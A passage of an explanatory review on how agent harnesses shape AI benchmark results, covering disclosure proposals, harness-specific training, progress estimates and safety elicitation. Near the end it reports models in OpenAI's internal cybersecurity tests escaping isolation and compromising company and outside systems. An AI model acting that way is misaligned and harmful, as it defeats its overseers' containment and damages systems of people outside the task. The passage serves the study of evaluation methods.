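The full harness beat the minimal one by an average of 10 points, far more than luck is likely to produce. The paper's two headline figures are less convincing. One is that the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. Zhang and colleagues chose three models that a leaderboard placed close together and deliberately left basic features out of the minimal harness, and both choices tend to raise that ratio. It drops to about 3.3 when the minimal harness is excluded.

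Pairs of models also swapped places in six of nine comparisons, the most possible with three models and three harnesses. But if the models were equally good and chance alone set their ranking in each harness, six swaps would still occur 47% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a harness can matter more than the choice among near-equal models, but weak evidence that the harness changes which model is best.

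Disclosing a harness's details takes less work than running a factorial experiment, and researchers have made several proposals for what to disclose. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" with seven headings, including tools, context, checks and permissions. Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components and want a versioned record, because some agents can edit their own tools and settings during a run. They note that AI laws in the EU, Colorado and South Korea require some relevant documentation but not a common harness record.

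Current practice falls well short of either proposal. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gives agent papers an average disclosure score of 0.38, compared with 0.66 for papers on older kinds of tests. Part of the gap exists because only the agent papers had a harness to disclose. The audit found omissions but no false statements.

Readers can learn from disclosure that two scores came from different harnesses, but not how many points the difference in harness accounts for. Someone still has to run the missing combinations of model and harness to measure that.

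### Model, scaffold and world reference

A harness can organise a model's work and also give it access to knowledge and checking tools that other people built. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* separates these two contributions in its Model, Scaffold and World Reference framework, which divides an agent's performance among the model, the software around it, and the outside information and tools it can use.

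The framework includes a reporting template with four headings: Identity, Policy, Budget and Trace. As the names suggest, a report would state which system ran, what rules it followed, what resource limits it had and what record it left. The paper applies the template to public reports that AI systems had solved open mathematical problems, and concludes that these reports lack information needed to separate the model's contribution from the support it received, such as a proof assistant that checks each step.

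*MuninAI* reports one of the largest harness gains, 49 points, but about 21 of those points depended on access to the web, so not all of the gain can be credited to better organisation.

Epoch AI ran a more controlled test on open mathematical problems. Five AI systems attempted the same problems with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero. Epoch AI's harness gave each model a command line, a text editor and a tool that reported its remaining time and tokens, but no network access. A separate program checked each proof. These conditions were the same for every model, so Astra's lead can't be due to a better harness or a larger budget. The test doesn't show how much the harness contributed to the 3%, because it used only one harness.

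### Whether a locked harness is fair

A locked harness may suit one developer's models better than another's. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares several developers' models in Claude Code, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 came first on repository-level coding. Anthropic also makes Claude Code, so some of that lead could come from a better fit between model and harness. Koc and colleagues' results show that this effect can be large, since GPT-6 Astra scored nine points lower in Claude Code than in OpenAI's Codex. But KAT-Coder, which had also trained in Claude Code, beat Opus on PinchBench, a test of everyday agent tasks.

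One reply is to test every model with the same harness, one that belongs to no model developer. Epoch AI has recommended mini-SWE-agent for coding, and it did about as well as Claude Code in Liu and Han's study. It is a reasonable choice for now but may not stay neutral, because KAT-Coder's developers already use it in training and others will have reason to do the same if it becomes the standard.

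Zhang and colleagues concede that any standard harness contains design choices that favour some models. They want disclosure rather than uniformity, and they accept a locked ranking if readers know which harness produced it.

Gundlach and colleagues would choose harnesses according to the leaderboard's purpose. To predict how models will perform in use, a leaderboard should test them all in the harness that people will use. To find the most that each model can do, it should try several harnesses and take the best score. The second method needs fresh runs of the best-scoring harness, because the highest of several scores is partly luck. NAAIMES makes a similar distinction for models without a harness. Evaluators should always mark answers in the same way, but they may adapt prompts and settings to each model if they want to find its best performance.

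A practical compromise is to run every model in both a common harness and its developer's own. This would roughly double the cost of a locked test, but it would measure how much each model gains from its developer's harness.

### Models trained inside a harness

Even a complete set of runs can't separate the model's contribution from the harness's if the developer trained the model inside the harness. If a model scores 50% alone and 65% in a harness, for example, training it in that harness can shrink the 15-point gap until the harness looks useless, or widen it until the harness looks indispensable.

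| Invented model | Alone | In the harness | Measured harness gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 65% | 15 |
| After absorbing the harness's habits | 63% | 65% | 2 |
| After coming to depend on the harness | 40% | 70% | 30 |

In the second row, removing the harness barely lowers the score, although the model learned its better habits while using it. In the third row, removing the harness lowers the score by 30 points, but 10 of those points are lost because the model has become worse at working without one.

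Developers sometimes try to train a harness's benefits into the model itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes "harness distillation", in which the developer uses a specialised harness to guide the model during training, then discards the harness. This can fail if the final harness lacks some of the tools used in training. In one experiment on planning chemical syntheses, a model trained on recordings from a harness with more tools kept calling tools that were no longer available, and its score stayed at 12%.

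The KAT-Coder report describes several ways a model can depend on its harness. The model may make more formatting errors when the tool protocol changes, behave worse when the conversation history is laid out differently, or fail to plan when the harness stops prompting it to reflect.

In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly. They trained one version of Qwen3-30B in a single base harness and another across 18 harnesses that differed in their instructions, tool names, tool output, context management and workflow. The scores below are for tasks that involve working with files.

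| Training | Base harness | 18 unseen harnesses | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.8% | 37.6% |
| One harness | 59.8% | 48.1% | 46.0% |
| 18 harnesses | 59.6% | 58.6% | 49.6% |

The model trained in one harness lost 11.7 points when it moved to the unseen harnesses, while the model trained in many lost only one point. The unseen harnesses can't be much harder in themselves, so most of the first model's loss reflects specialisation. The move was easier for the second model because the unseen harnesses were new combinations of components it had trained with. In Claude Code, which neither model had trained in, the first lost 13.8 points and the second lost 10.0, so most of the loss remained even after varied training.

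The two trained models started from the same weights and scored almost the same in the base harness. But one scored 11.7 points higher in the base harness than in the unseen harnesses, while the other scored only one point higher. The harness does cause the gain in each finished model, but the size of the gain depends on how the developer trained that model.

Training in a single harness still helped outside that harness, raising the Claude Code score by 8.4 points. *Harness-S* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different training method. The gains carried over to Claude Code and OpenClaw, but scores there stayed below those in the training harness.

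Some developers now deliberately vary the harness during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training across many small harnesses so that the model's strategies don't become tied to one. The finished model can still be sensitive to its harness. In Koc and colleagues' tests, MiMo-V2.6-Pro did much better in Claude Code than in Codex.

As with tool training, the original model's scores would help to separate the effects, but outsiders usually can't test that version of a proprietary model. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic gains from training Claude in Claude Code while adapting Claude Code to Claude, but they acknowledge that they can't show this with their data.

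### Estimates of AI progress

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for improvements made after a model's main training. They asked how much more training compute would have raised the score by the same amount. If S(C) is the score of a model trained with compute C, and Sₕ(C) is its score with a harness, the compute-equivalent gain G satisfies

S(G × C) = Sₕ(C).

According to a summary by Gundlach and colleagues, some techniques helped as much as multiplying training compute by 10 to 100. LATS, a harness that explores a tree of possible actions, helped as much as multiplying it by about 10.

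Compute-equivalent gain makes different improvements comparable, but it is sensitive to the test. If ten times the compute adds eight points, a harness that adds four points has a compute-equivalent gain of about 3. On a nearly saturated test, where ten times the compute adds only one point, the same four points give a gain of 10,000. The 2023 figures are also dated, because harnesses have since become much more complex and models now train inside them.

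Harness improvements can still be large relative to progress in models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year. The largest effect in their data, a hundredfold cut in cost from a harness change, therefore equals about two years of that progress.

If each new model arrives with a newer harness, a chart of the best scores over time measures the progress of whole systems. That is the right measure for predicting what AI systems will be able to do, but it is misleading for predicting what the next training run will add, because some of the past gains came from software that older models could perhaps have used too. Running the older models in the new harness would help show whether they could. But if they do badly because they never trained in it, the result will understate how much harness design contributed.

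Progress estimates also depend on the budget. METR (2026) describes ways to compare agents by how their scores change with spending, and it counts choosing the best of several attempts as part of the harness. A score at one fixed budget is enough only if more spending would hardly change it. METR also sees some reason to believe that new models reach scores that older ones couldn't have reached at almost any price, an advance that a low-budget comparison would miss.

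### Safety evaluation

Safety evaluators often need to know whether a model could do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, if a skilled person tried to make it. They therefore try to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes harnesses among its elicitation techniques, along with command-line access and choosing the best of several answers.

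A test of dangerous capabilities may still need a harness even if the harness adds nothing on AIME or GPQA Diamond. The best models have almost no room to improve on either test, so even a very useful harness would appear to do nothing. The tasks also differ, because a model can answer a chemistry question in one response but needs tools to explore a network. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that on WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, the gap between GPT-4o alone and in a browser harness can exceed 40%.

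Someone who wants to misuse a model can choose whichever harness works best, so an average effect near zero is also the wrong statistic for assessing dangerous capabilities. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task has the capability, but a failure may be due to either the model or the harness. Testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 only in the standard harness would have greatly underestimated its ability.

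*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulators should make developers state and defend assumptions of this kind, including that elicitation was adequate and that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the real danger. It proposes halting AI development if developers can't justify them. A null result on AIME would be a poor defence of either assumption.

Official guidance on elicitation is more developed for single responses than for agents. NAAIMES warns that poor elicitation can hide a capability and that tuning on the final test can exaggerate one. It does not cover agent evaluations, partly because harness design raises further problems, and refers evaluators to other documents. One is METR's (2024) example protocol, which advises evaluators to improve the agent on development tasks and then measure it on separate tasks, with a set token budget for each. Another is a draft from NIST,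 the US standards agency, that covers both language models and agents and was announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold outside the test.

A harness can also change how a model tends to behave, as well as what it can do. Gertler and colleagues recount that in July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, models escaped their isolation and compromised some of the company's research systems and other organisations' systems. OpenAI then built a test of this behaviour. In preliminary results, models running in the production harness with its system prompt were in some cases more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task than models in the research set-up.

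That figure comes from one developer and one test. If further tests confirm it, an evaluation in the production harness would be weak evidence of how the same model behaves in someone else's. A company that lets customers build their own harnesses would need to test the model's behaviour in those conditions too.
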